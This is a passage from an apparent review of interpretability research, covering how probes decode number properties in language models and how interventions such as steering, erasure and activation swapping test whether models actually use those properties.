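The comparison favours the probe, which had learned from 8,000 labelled questions while the model saw one example. Some models also seem not to have taken up the task at all. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, a habit that gives about 50% whether or not a model can compare numbers. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the solved example, Llama-2 switched to always naming the other position, so it was copying the position of the example's answer. Mistral did the same to a lesser extent. (The appendix says that the answer originally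 came second, but the printed example has it first, so one of them must be a mistake.)

A footnote in the paper complicates this explanation. It reports that language models compare numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy, but it doesn't specify the models or the prompt. If this result covers Llama-2 and Mistral with a similar prompt, those models can do the comparison, and the copying occurs only when the notations differ.

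Adding examples to the prompt helped every model, though going beyond about five brought little further gain. The answers in these examples alternated between first and second place, which stopped Llama-2 and Mistral from answering by position. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so at least part of the original failure was not a lack of ability. But when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other, as 5.7 × 10² and 580 are, the small models still performed at about chance. Yuchi and colleagues mention as a possible reason that the five examples included no close pairs. *1,729 vs. 1729* (2026) similarly reports that accuracy drops for numbers in uncommon scripts and formats, and that solved examples greatly narrow the gap.

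Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 8,000 questions used to train the probes, using LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights. The average accuracy of the models' answers rose from 57.3% to 91.6%, which reduced the gap to the original probes from 39 points to 5. Llama-3.1's answers became more accurate than its original probe. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to compare the numbers, so these results don't prove that they could already do so.

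*RepProbe* (2026) removes a different advantage of the probe, its greater complexity, in models that count repeated actions in videos. The probe and the model's own output map are both linear and read the same final-layer vector. The probe nevertheless recovered counts that the models reported poorly. When the answer had to be a number word from "one" to "twenty", one model settled on "fifteen" and another on "eighteen". The probe's training still gives it an advantage, because its weights only have to distinguish counts, while the model's output map serves the whole vocabulary.

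Researchers could look for a hidden comparison in Llama-2 and Mistral without training anything. They would calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the two numbers as an answer, and check whether the first number's advantage over the second is greater when the first is larger. A general preference for the second number would shift all of these differences by about the same amount, so it would hardly affect their AUROC, which depends only on how they rank. An AUROC well above 0.5 would show that the model's output probabilities reflect the comparison, even though its preference for the second number obscures this in its answers.

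### Does the probe do the comparing?

The probe may also be doing part of the comparison itself. Yuchi and colleagues generated 1,400 pairs for each length from 2 to 9 digits, which suggests that both numbers in a pair have the same length. In that case the exponent is irrelevant, and the number with the larger first digit is the larger number. If the numbers are evenly spread, the first digits are equal in one ninth of pairs. A probe that compared only first digits and guessed when they were equal would be right in

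8/9 + 1/18 = 94.4%

of cases. This calculation isn't in the paper, but the probes for OLMo-2 (93.5%) and Llama-3.1 (94.8%) did about equally well.

The other probes did better, but a linear probe on the raw digits could in principle order every such pair by aligning the digits from the left and subtracting one weighted sum from the other. The paper reports neither this baseline nor one with an untrained network, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show that the models had already compared the numbers.

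Results on close pairs are better evidence that some of the models had compared the numbers. Yuchi and colleagues also trained a regression to predict log₂(a/b) from the last token of the question. In four of the seven models, the classifier was much more accurate than this regression when a and b were close. They infer that these models presumably compare the numbers internally. The classifier might also have done better because logistic regression depends most on pairs near the border between the two answers, while a regression on the ratio has to fit all pairs. But this wouldn't explain why the classifier had a clear advantage in only four models.

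### Do better probes go with better answers?

If models use the information that probes read, models with better probe results should give better answers. Yuchi and colleagues found this correlation for probes on the first three layers. They suggest that information in early layers is more useful because later layers can still work with it.

Seven models are few for a correlation, and the two that answered best are both from the Qwen family, so other features of that family could explain the correlation. Probe accuracy, which ranged from 93.5% to 98.9%, is much less closely related to how well the models answered. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.45, and seven unrelated pairs of values would show one at least this strong about 30% of the time. Llama-2, for example, had the second-best probe but ranked second-worst on answers.

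To test for a causal link, Yuchi and colleagues added the probe's loss to the fine-tuning objective:

total loss = answer loss + 0.02 · probe loss

The answer loss is the usual next-token prediction loss. The probe loss measures how badly a comparison probe does on the hidden state 90% of the way through the network. Training the model and the probe together pushes the model to make the comparison easier for the probe to read. The table shows how often the models answered correctly after this training.

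| Model | One example in the prompt | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
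| Average | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

About half of the average gain of 3.2 points comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Of the 1,600 questions, Llama-2 correctly answered only two more, and Llama-3.1 correctly answered ten fewer. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so such small differences may be due to chance.

Yuchi and colleagues interpret the gain as a sign that better knowledge causes better answers. But the probe loss trains the model on which number is larger, which is also what the answer has to state, so the extra loss may simply act as more training on the answer. A loss for the size of each number would better test whether representing sizes more precisely improves the model's answers. Yuchi and colleagues tried one and it didn't help, presumably because the sizes were already easy to read.

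The researchers caution, "Probing reveals representation, not usage." They didn't change the hidden states while a model was answering, so they can't say whether the answer depended on what the probe read.

### Correct results behind wrong answers

Comparing probes and answers on individual questions avoids the problem of having only seven models. Sun and colleagues did this for the three-digit additions described earlier. Gemma 2 2B got only about 1% of 319,972 such additions wrong, almost always in the hundreds digit. The researchers therefore chose a set of questions of which the model got about half wrong. In addition to the probes for the hundreds digit of the model's output, they trained probes for the hundreds digit of the correct sum, which also reached over 90% accuracy in the late layers.

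A probe that could only read the model's output would find the correct digit in about half of these cases. A probe that reaches 90% overall must therefore be right in at least 80% of the cases the model gets wrong. This means the hidden states contain information about the correct sum that the model's answers don't reflect.

This information need not be a complete, correct sum. In one of the paper's examples, Gemma answers 2,745 instead of 2,645. If the model is often off by one in the hundreds digit under recognisable conditions, a probe trained on hundreds of its errors can learn to correct them.

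Sun and colleagues also built error detectors. The simplest type uses one probe to predict the model's output and another to predict the correct digit, and reports an error when the two predictions differ. Another is a small neural network trained to predict directly whether the answer is right. Most detectors exceeded 90% accuracy and the best reached about 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

These scores depend on the balanced test set. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. At Gemma's natural error rate of about 1%, it would raise about five false alarms for every error it finds.

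Detectors trained only on bare additions were also about 85% accurate on word problems where the model wrote out its additions as equations. Similar detectors reached up to 72% on free-form solutions. One detector flagged 200 of 685 steps as errors, 178 of them correctly. Sun and colleagues then prompted the model to redo the flagged steps. With the most successful prompt, it fixed only 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and did not change any of the 22 steps that were already correct.

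A detector may partly respond to the model's uncertainty. Kadlčík and colleagues found that two small models, Llama 3 1B and OLMo 2 1B, tend to assign a lower probability to their output when it is wrong. A cut-off on that probability would be a useful baseline for the detectors, but Sun and colleagues don't report one.

Štefánik and colleagues used their sinusoidal probes to look for the correct results of arithmetic problems in Llama 3.2 3B. The probes found the correct result more often when the model's answer was right. They also found it at some layer in 56.8% of the model's subtraction errors, 26.3% of its multiplication errors and 94.4% of its division errors. This criterion is generous because a correct reading at one layer counts even if the readings at all the others are wrong. A user who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which layer to trust.

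### Arithmetic errors and number embeddings

Kadlčík and colleagues tested whether models make more mistakes with numbers whose embeddings the sinusoidal probe misreads. They gave the models additions of numbers below 500 and subtractions of numbers below 1,000, with no solved examples. The table shows how often the models answered wrongly and what share of those wrong answers involved at least one operand that the probe misread.

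| Model | Errors in addition | With a misread operand | Errors in subtraction | With a misread operand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.2% | 39.1% | 28.1% | 9.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.1% | 21.3% | 0.4% | 29.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.2% | 41.2% | 0.2% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.6% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 8.0% | 0.01% | 0.0% |

According to the abstract, the precision of the embeddings explains a large portion of the errors. This is plausible at best, and only for the OLMo models. Even for those models, the shares mean little unless we know what fraction of all questions contain a misread number. If the probe misread 5% of the numbers, about 10% of questions would contain one by chance.

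The chance rate can be calculated for Llama 3 1B because the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The additions used the numbers from 1 to 499, so 4 is the only misread operand. It occurs in 0.4% of possible additions but in 4.6% of the errors, about eleven times the share expected by chance. The model therefore answers roughly 30% of additions involving 4 incorrectly, compared with 2.6% of all additions. In subtraction, 4, 977 and 999 occur in 0.6% of possible questions and 0.4% of the errors, so the only sign of a link between the probe's misreadings and this model's errors is the number 4 in addition.

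A well-supported link between the numbers a probe misreads and the model's wrong answers would be stronger evidence that the model uses the probed information than decodability alone. A probe can succeed even if the information it reads doesn't affect the model's answers, and then its errors have no direct reason to coincide with the model's. The errors can still coincide if they share a cause. For example, a number that is rare in the training text may have a poor embedding and may also appear in few training sums. An intervention can separate these explanations by changing the number's representation while keeping the question and the model's weights the same.

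Researchers could test parity the same way, by checking whether a model answers questions like "Is 84 even?" wrong more often when a probe misreads the number's parity. None of the studies in this section does this for parity or divisibility.

Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the four misread embeddings in Llama 3 1B so that the same probe, left unchanged, read them correctly. Errors in additions involving the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and errors in multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. They describe the scale of the experiment as anecdotal. They report no control in which they change the embeddings by the same amount in another direction, so it's unclear how much of the improvement depends on the probe's pattern. The earlier case of OLMo 2 32B shows that accurate addition doesn't require that pattern in every model.

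## Interventions that test whether a model uses a property

A match between a probe's errors and a model's errors is only a correlation, so testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention. Researchers can use four main kinds.

| Intervention | Applied to "Is 84 even?" | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Add a direction | push the hidden state of 84 towards "odd" along the probe's direction | a strong push can disturb the model in other ways |
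| Erase a property | delete the directions from which a probe reads parity | parity may survive in a nonlinear form, and other properties may disappear |
| Swap activations | replace the hidden state of 84 with that of 85 | everything else that differs between 84 and 85 also changes |
| Block attention | stop the answer's position from reading the position of 84 | this removes all information from that position, not just parity |

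Ideally, an intervention changes the property completely and leaves everything else unchanged. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) warns that researchers often can't guarantee the second condition when they edit hidden states. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) argues that researchers should measure how well an intervention meets both conditions before drawing conclusions about the model.

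### Pushing a number up or down

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the size direction found by their probes affects a model's sums. They gave Mistral-7B additions of 4-digit numbers. At each chosen layer they changed the hidden state h to

h′ = h + 2·w/‖w‖

where w holds the weights of the probe for the model's own answer. The change raises the probe's reading of log₂ of the answer by 2‖w‖, so if the model uses this direction, it should give a larger answer.

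The edit worked best at layers 14 to 19, where the model gave a larger number in 73% of 1,000 test questions. As baselines, Zhu and colleagues added a random direction or the hidden state's own direction, which only makes the vector longer. The probe's direction did far better than the hidden state's own direction.

This is evidence that the direction affects the answer, but the test counted any larger number as a success. An edit that replaced the answer with a random number of similar size would succeed about half the time. A stricter test would check whether the answer grows by the factor the probe predicts. When Levy and Geva adapted the method to aim at a specific number in Llama-3-8B, it produced that number less than 1% of the time.

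In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) made finer edits, but to facts rather than to numbers in the input. They asked Llama 2 questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and took the hidden state at the end of the name. For each property, they used 1,000 well-known people or places to find the directions that best predicted the model's own answers. They then moved the states of 100 other people or places along one direction at a time, in 80 steps.

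Without an edit, the 13-billion-parameter model correctly gave Popper's birth year as 1902. With edits along one direction, its answers ran from 1880 to 2012 in almost perfect order. The answers were less orderly with edits along the direction that best predicted birth years. As the push towards earlier years grew stronger, the answer dropped to 1619 and then jumped back up to 1888.

Heinzerling and Inui measured the effect by the rank correlation between the strength of the push and the number in the model's answer. The correlation was 0.84 for birth years, 0.88 for elevations and 0.65 for populations. Rank correlation reflects only the order of the answers, so it can be high even if the numbers are implausible. For example, the model's answers for the population of the German town of Zittau rose from 40,000 to 7.5 billion.

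Probe scores predicted the effects of these edits poorly. Elevation was the hardest property for probes to predict, with an R squared of 0.43, compared with at least 0.79 for population. But the edits changed elevations in a more orderly way than populations.

The edits also had large side effects. Pushing along birth-year directions changed the answers to questions about the year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since someone born later usually dies later. But on average, edits to one property changed the others with a correlation of 0.58 in the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.85 for the intended property. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.53 for the other properties and 0.65 for the intended one. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have a general direction from small to large numbers, which it converts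 into years or metres depending on the question.

### Changing one digit

Levy and Geva used their circular probes to edit single digits. Opposite points on a probe's circle represent digits that are five apart, so reversing the hidden state's position in the probe's plane should add 5 to the digit, wrapping around to 0 after 9. They gave Llama-3-8B the prompt "375 + 0 =" and made this edit to the tens digit at layer 3, which should change the answer to 325. They did this for each digit of every number from 0 to 999.

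| Digit edited | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

"Close" presumably means off by at most one unit of the edited digit. (The printed definition requires an error smaller than that, but for the units digit only exact hits would then count.)

Levy and Geva compare the exact hits with a very easy baseline of 0.1%, the success rate of replacing the number with a random one. An edit that merely scrambled the chosen digit and left the others alone would hit the intended digit in one of nine cases, or 11%, about as often as the real edits did. It would come close in about 31% of cases, so the observed 47% to 50% is better evidence that the circle's geometry matters. Even scrambling one digit without disturbing the others would suggest that the model represents digits separately.

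Levy and Geva had to multiply the reversed component by 19 to get these results, and they chose that factor because it was the largest at which the model still answered with a number. Such a large change takes the hidden state far from anything that normally occurs in the model, so the results may be weak evidence of how the model usually works. A normal-sized reversal wasn't enough, which they acknowledge could mean that the model also represents the digit elsewhere.

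The units digit results also bear on parity, although Levy and Geva don't discuss this. Adding 5 to the last digit changes a number's parity. For 375 the target is 370, so an answer that misses by one, 369 or 371, is odd like the original. If the close results include the exact ones, about 35% of the answers missed by one and therefore kept the original parity. A separate parity feature that the edit didn't change could cause this by pulling the answer from 370 towards its odd neighbours. An imprecise edit could also cause it. The share of answers that miss by two would help to distinguish these explanations, since 368 and 372 are even and a parity feature would make them rare.

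Zhou and colleagues intervened on the waves in their fine-tuned GPT-2 and concluded that they are causally important for the model's sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix model of addition by replacing hidden states with points on a fitted helix. If a model still adds correctly after this replacement, the helix contains enough information for addition. But the helix includes a line and four circles, so the result doesn't show that the model needs the period-2 circle for parity. To test that, one would have to rotate only that circle and check whether the model answers 15 + 93 with an odd number.

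### Erasing a property

Instead of changing a property to a different value, researchers can try to remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for grammatical properties in BERT, using a procedure with four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Project the hidden states so that they no longer vary along the classifier's directions.
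3. Repeat both steps until a new classifier does no better than always giving the most common answer.
4. Pass the projected states to the rest of the model and measure how much worse it predicts words.

Deleting directions can hurt a model's performance whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows some of their results for the last layer. Each hidden state has 768 entries, and the model has to reproduce a word it has seen.

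| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words correct before | After random deletion | After deleting the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

A probe identified where phrases start with accuracy well above the 59% it would get by always giving the same answer, but deleting this information did not harm the model's performance. Across six properties, probe accuracy was practically unrelated to how much deletion harmed performance.

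The random control matters most for grammatical relations. Deleting information about them cut accuracy by 87 points, but deleting random directions did almost as much damage because only 30 directions were left. For coarse parts of speech, the gap between the two deletions is much larger. When Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct part-of-speech labels and retrained its output step, accuracy recovered fully, so the labels could replace nearly everything useful that the deletion had removed.

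A number's properties are hard to separate. For example, the directions that encode the last digit also encode parity and the remainder mod 5. If a model fails on "Is 84 even?" after researchers erase the last digit, it could have been using either the digit or its parity.

Erasing only parity can fail for the opposite reason, because it can remove too little. Suppose a hidden state contains a parity wave and a circle for the last digit. The procedure would delete the wave and then stop, because even and odd digits have the same average position on the circle, which leaves a fitted linear classifier at chance. But each digit still has its own position on the circle, so a later layer could work out parity again. An unchanged answer after the erasure would therefore not show that the model ignores parity.

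Elazar and colleagues found something similar in BERT. After they erased information about coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The researchers stress that their method removes only information that a linear classifier can find.

### Swapping activations between prompts

Copying a hidden state from another prompt avoids an unnaturally strong push, because the model produces that state in normal use. Zhu and colleagues ran Mistral-7B on a question such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?" and then with 9999 in place of 5678. They copied the hidden state for one digit from the second run into the first. The next table shows the results at layer 8. Its second column gives the part of 9999 that the model has processed by that position.

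| Digit position | Number read so far in the 9999 run | New answer | Equivalent sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9 | 10,912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| 2nd | 99 | 7,212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 3rd | 999 | 6,932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| 4th | 9,999 | 6,913 | 5679 + 1234 |

The last row is evidence against the idea that the model adds using the sizes that probes read. A probe can read a number's approximate size at its last digit, so the copied state should contain a size near 9,999. But the answer rose by only 1, from 6,912 to 6,913. The model used the copied state as a single digit. The same happened at the earlier positions, where probes can read the partial number.

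Later layers might have corrected the size using the other digits, which Zhu and colleagues left in place. But the result still limits what their other experiment shows. In that experiment, they changed the model's sums by editing its representation of the answer along the size direction, but this doesn't show that the model uses the sizes of the numbers it adds.

Probes could also decode the first number from the hidden states of later words in the question, but swapping those states had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model has only "memorized" the number at most positions. The effect also depended on the layer. Before layer 14, the hidden states of the digits mattered and the hidden state of the question's last token hardly did, while after layer 20 the reverse was true. A probe trained on a number's own tokens in a late layer could therefore find information that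 no longer affects the answer.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found a similar gap in multi-step problems. They gave Qwen2.5-7B problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", which the model solves by writing out each step. Probes could decode the value of B about half the time while the model was still processing the problem.

Kudo and colleagues replaced a model's hidden states with those from a run on another problem, one equation and four layers at a time. Replacing the states at "B = 2 + 3" in the problem had almost no effect when the model later wrote "B = 5". Replacing them at the same equation in the model's written steps did change the result. The early value of B therefore seems to play little part in the answer.

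However, the researchers kept the written steps fixed up to the token they were testing. By then, the original equation "B = 2 + 3" had appeared a second time, so the model could calculate B again. The experiment shows that the model doesn't depend on the early value when it can recalculate B, but it might use that value if it had to answer immediately. In some other model families, swapping states in the problem did have a weak effect.

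A swap can also change the answer without making it follow the other prompt. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes such a case, in which researchers tried to change the word with which a model completes a rhyme. Copying the hidden state from a prompt with a different rhyme lowered the score of the original word by 9.72 points on the model's internal scale. But the model never chose the intended word. If the researchers had measured only whether the swap disrupted the original answer, it would have looked like a success. (Looking only at the model's first choice can hide a real effect too, because the intended word may become much more likely without coming first.)

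### A quotient that the model doesn't pass on

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers on a task in which the formula for the answer suggests what the model should calculate along the way. The model receives a number N, a base B and a position D, and has to give the digit at position D when N is written in base B. Positions count from the right, starting at 0. The answer is

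⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 255 and B = 16, the powers of the base are 1, 16 and 256.

| D | N / B^D | Rounded down | Remainder mod 16 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 255 | 255 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 | 00 |

In base 16, 255 has two digits, both equal to 15. Position 2 lies beyond them, so the answer there is 00.

Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer networks from different random starting weights. They used numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. On new combinations of numbers and bases, the networks gave the right answer 99.83% of the time.

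They then trained linear probes for each step of the formula. At the token for D, which comes after N and B in the prompt, the probes predicted B^D with an R squared of 1.00 and, at layer 2, the quotient N / B^D with an R squared of 0.96. The probes could read the final answer late in the network, at the positions that produce the output. These results suggest that the model follows the formula step by step and that the D token passes the quotient on to the output.

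Two baselines weaken this interpretation. A linear regression on the values of N, B and D predicted the quotient with an R squared of 0.50, so the quotient can be partly predicted without a network. Probes on the same networks before training did much better than that regression, and in some cases nearly as well as probes on the trained networks. For the quotient at the D token, training closed at most 33% of the gap between the untrained network's R squared and a perfect 1. If the untrained R squared were 0.90, the trained one would be at most about 0.93. The corresponding figure was 98% for B^D and 89% for the final answer.

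The perfect score for B^D may also be partly due to how Darade and Thorat split their data. Their probes used 10 held-out bases, most with four possible positions, giving only about 45 combinations of B and D. Because they split the examples at random, a probe could have memorised a value for nearly every combination.

To find out what the output uses, Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the output positions to the D token.

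| Layers in which they blocked attention to D | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.1% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.9% |
| all (0 to 9) | 32.1% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.8% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.0% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.1% |

The output relies mostly on information it receives from the D token in the first few layers, especially layer 1. Probes read the quotient best slightly later, but they could already read it quite well in the earliest layers, so blocking attention doesn't show whether the output receives the quotient or just the value of D.

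Darade and Thorat settled this by replacing the D token's keys and values with those from another prompt, the donor, but only for the output positions. In each attention step, a token's key determines how much other positions attend to it, and its value is the information they receive. The swap left the hidden states of the original prompt's D token unchanged.

Each donor differed from the original prompt in only one of N, B and D. The quotient depends on all three, so if the output received the quotient from the D token, all three kinds of donor should change the answer. The table gives an example of each kind for the original prompt N = 255, B = 16, D = 1, whose answer is 15. The examples and predictions are illustrative calculations, and the last column gives Darade and Thorat's results over all test prompts.

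| Donor | Donor's quotient | Answer if D passes on the quotient | Answer if D passes on only its position | Result over all test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 100, B = 16, D = 1 | 6.25 | 06 | 15 | 100% keep the original answer |
| N = 255, B = 10, D = 1 | 25.5 | 09 | 15 | 100% keep the original answer |
| N = 255, B = 16, D = 2 | 0.996 | 00 | 00 | 99.84% give the donor's answer |

(The 09 in the second row is the remainder when 25 is divided by the original base, 16.) A donor with D = 0 would be useless here because its answer is also 15, so Darade and Thorat used only donors whose answers differed from the original answer.

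The results are consistent with the D token passing on only the requested position. This is stronger evidence than an erasure with no effect, because the same method changed nearly every answer when D differed, so the swap was strong enough to influence the model.

The D token is also the last token before the output, so only the output positions can attend to it, and the quotient in its hidden states has practically no other way to influence the answer. The quotient may be a by-product. Darade and Thorat suggest that, since all positions share the same weights, calculations useful at the output may also happen at positions where they serve no purpose.

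The networks may still calculate a quotient at the output positions, which Darade and Thorat didn't analyse in detail. They also searched for the attention links that matter and found that information about N, B and D mostly reaches the output separately. Networks with only these links still answered correctly 93.4% of the time. But these are small networks trained on a single task, and the swaps tested only one route within them. A pretrained model might pass on more of what probes can read.

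Sharma and colleagues likewise found that deleting the few directions that encoded distance had almost no effect on their bracket models, although deleting the same number of random directions damaged them substantially.

### Parity, divisibility and primality

A brief search of arXiv found no study that changed a parity, remainder or primality feature while a pretrained model answered a question such as "Is 84 even?" or "Is 97 prime?", but the search was too limited to rule one out. In the closest result, Levy and Geva edited the units digit, but their model only had to repeat a number, so its answer didn't depend on parity as such.

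Llama-3-8B would be a good model for the missing experiment, because both parity and remainders mod 3 can be read from its number embeddings. Before making any edits, researchers would need to confirm that the model correctly answers questions such as "Is 84 even?". They should also ask "Is 84 odd?", because an edit that only makes the model answer "no" more often would look like a success on the first question.

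The edit could copy only the parity component from another number:

h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

Here h is the hidden state of 84, h_donor is the hidden state of the other number, and P keeps only the directions that a probe uses to decode parity. The intervention keeps the component within its normal range, so it needs no factor of 19. The researchers would apply it at the number's token from an early layer onwards, because later layers could otherwise restore the original parity.

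The donor should differ from the original number in the remainder being tested but match it in the others. If the original is 84, a suitable donor for testing parity is 99, which is odd but has the same remainders mod 3 and mod 5 because the two numbers differ by 15. For remainders mod 3, a suitable donor is 94, which has the same last digit as 84 but isn't divisible by 3. As a control, 114 has the same remainders as 84 mod 2, 3 and 5, so copying its component shouldn't change any of these answers.

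If the model uses parity, the edit with 99 should have the following effects.

| Question about 84 | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Is it even? | yes | no |
| Is it odd? | no | yes |
| Is it divisible by 6? | yes | no, if the model combines parity with divisibility by 3 |
| Is it divisible by 3? | yes | yes |
| Is it larger than 80? | yes | yes |
| Which number is it? | 84 | 84 |

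The last three questions check that the edit hasn't turned 84 into a different number. If the model now calls the number 99, its answer "no" to "Is it even?" shows only that it can answer questions about 99. The researchers would also need to confirm that a change of the same size in a random direction leaves the answers the same.

If the answer to "Is 84 even?" doesn't change, the next step is to copy more of the donor's state, such as everything that carries the last digit, and finally the whole state. If copying the last digit changes the answer but copying parity alone doesn't, the model probably computes parity from the digit when answering, and the direction found by the parity probe has little effect on the answer.

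The same method could show how a model identifies primes. The number 97 is prime and leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. Researchers could change the model's representation of this remainder to 0 and first check that the model now classifies 97 as divisible by 3. Next, they would test whether it still classifies 97 as prime. The answer should change to "not prime" if the model tests for small divisors, but stay "prime" if it has memorised 97 as a prime.

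This edit isn't possible for divisibility by 7 in Llama-3-8B, because the probe for the remainder failed and so gives no directions to change. Researchers could still swap whole hidden states to find where the model's output depends on the number, or run the experiment on DeepSeek-V3, where the probe succeeded.
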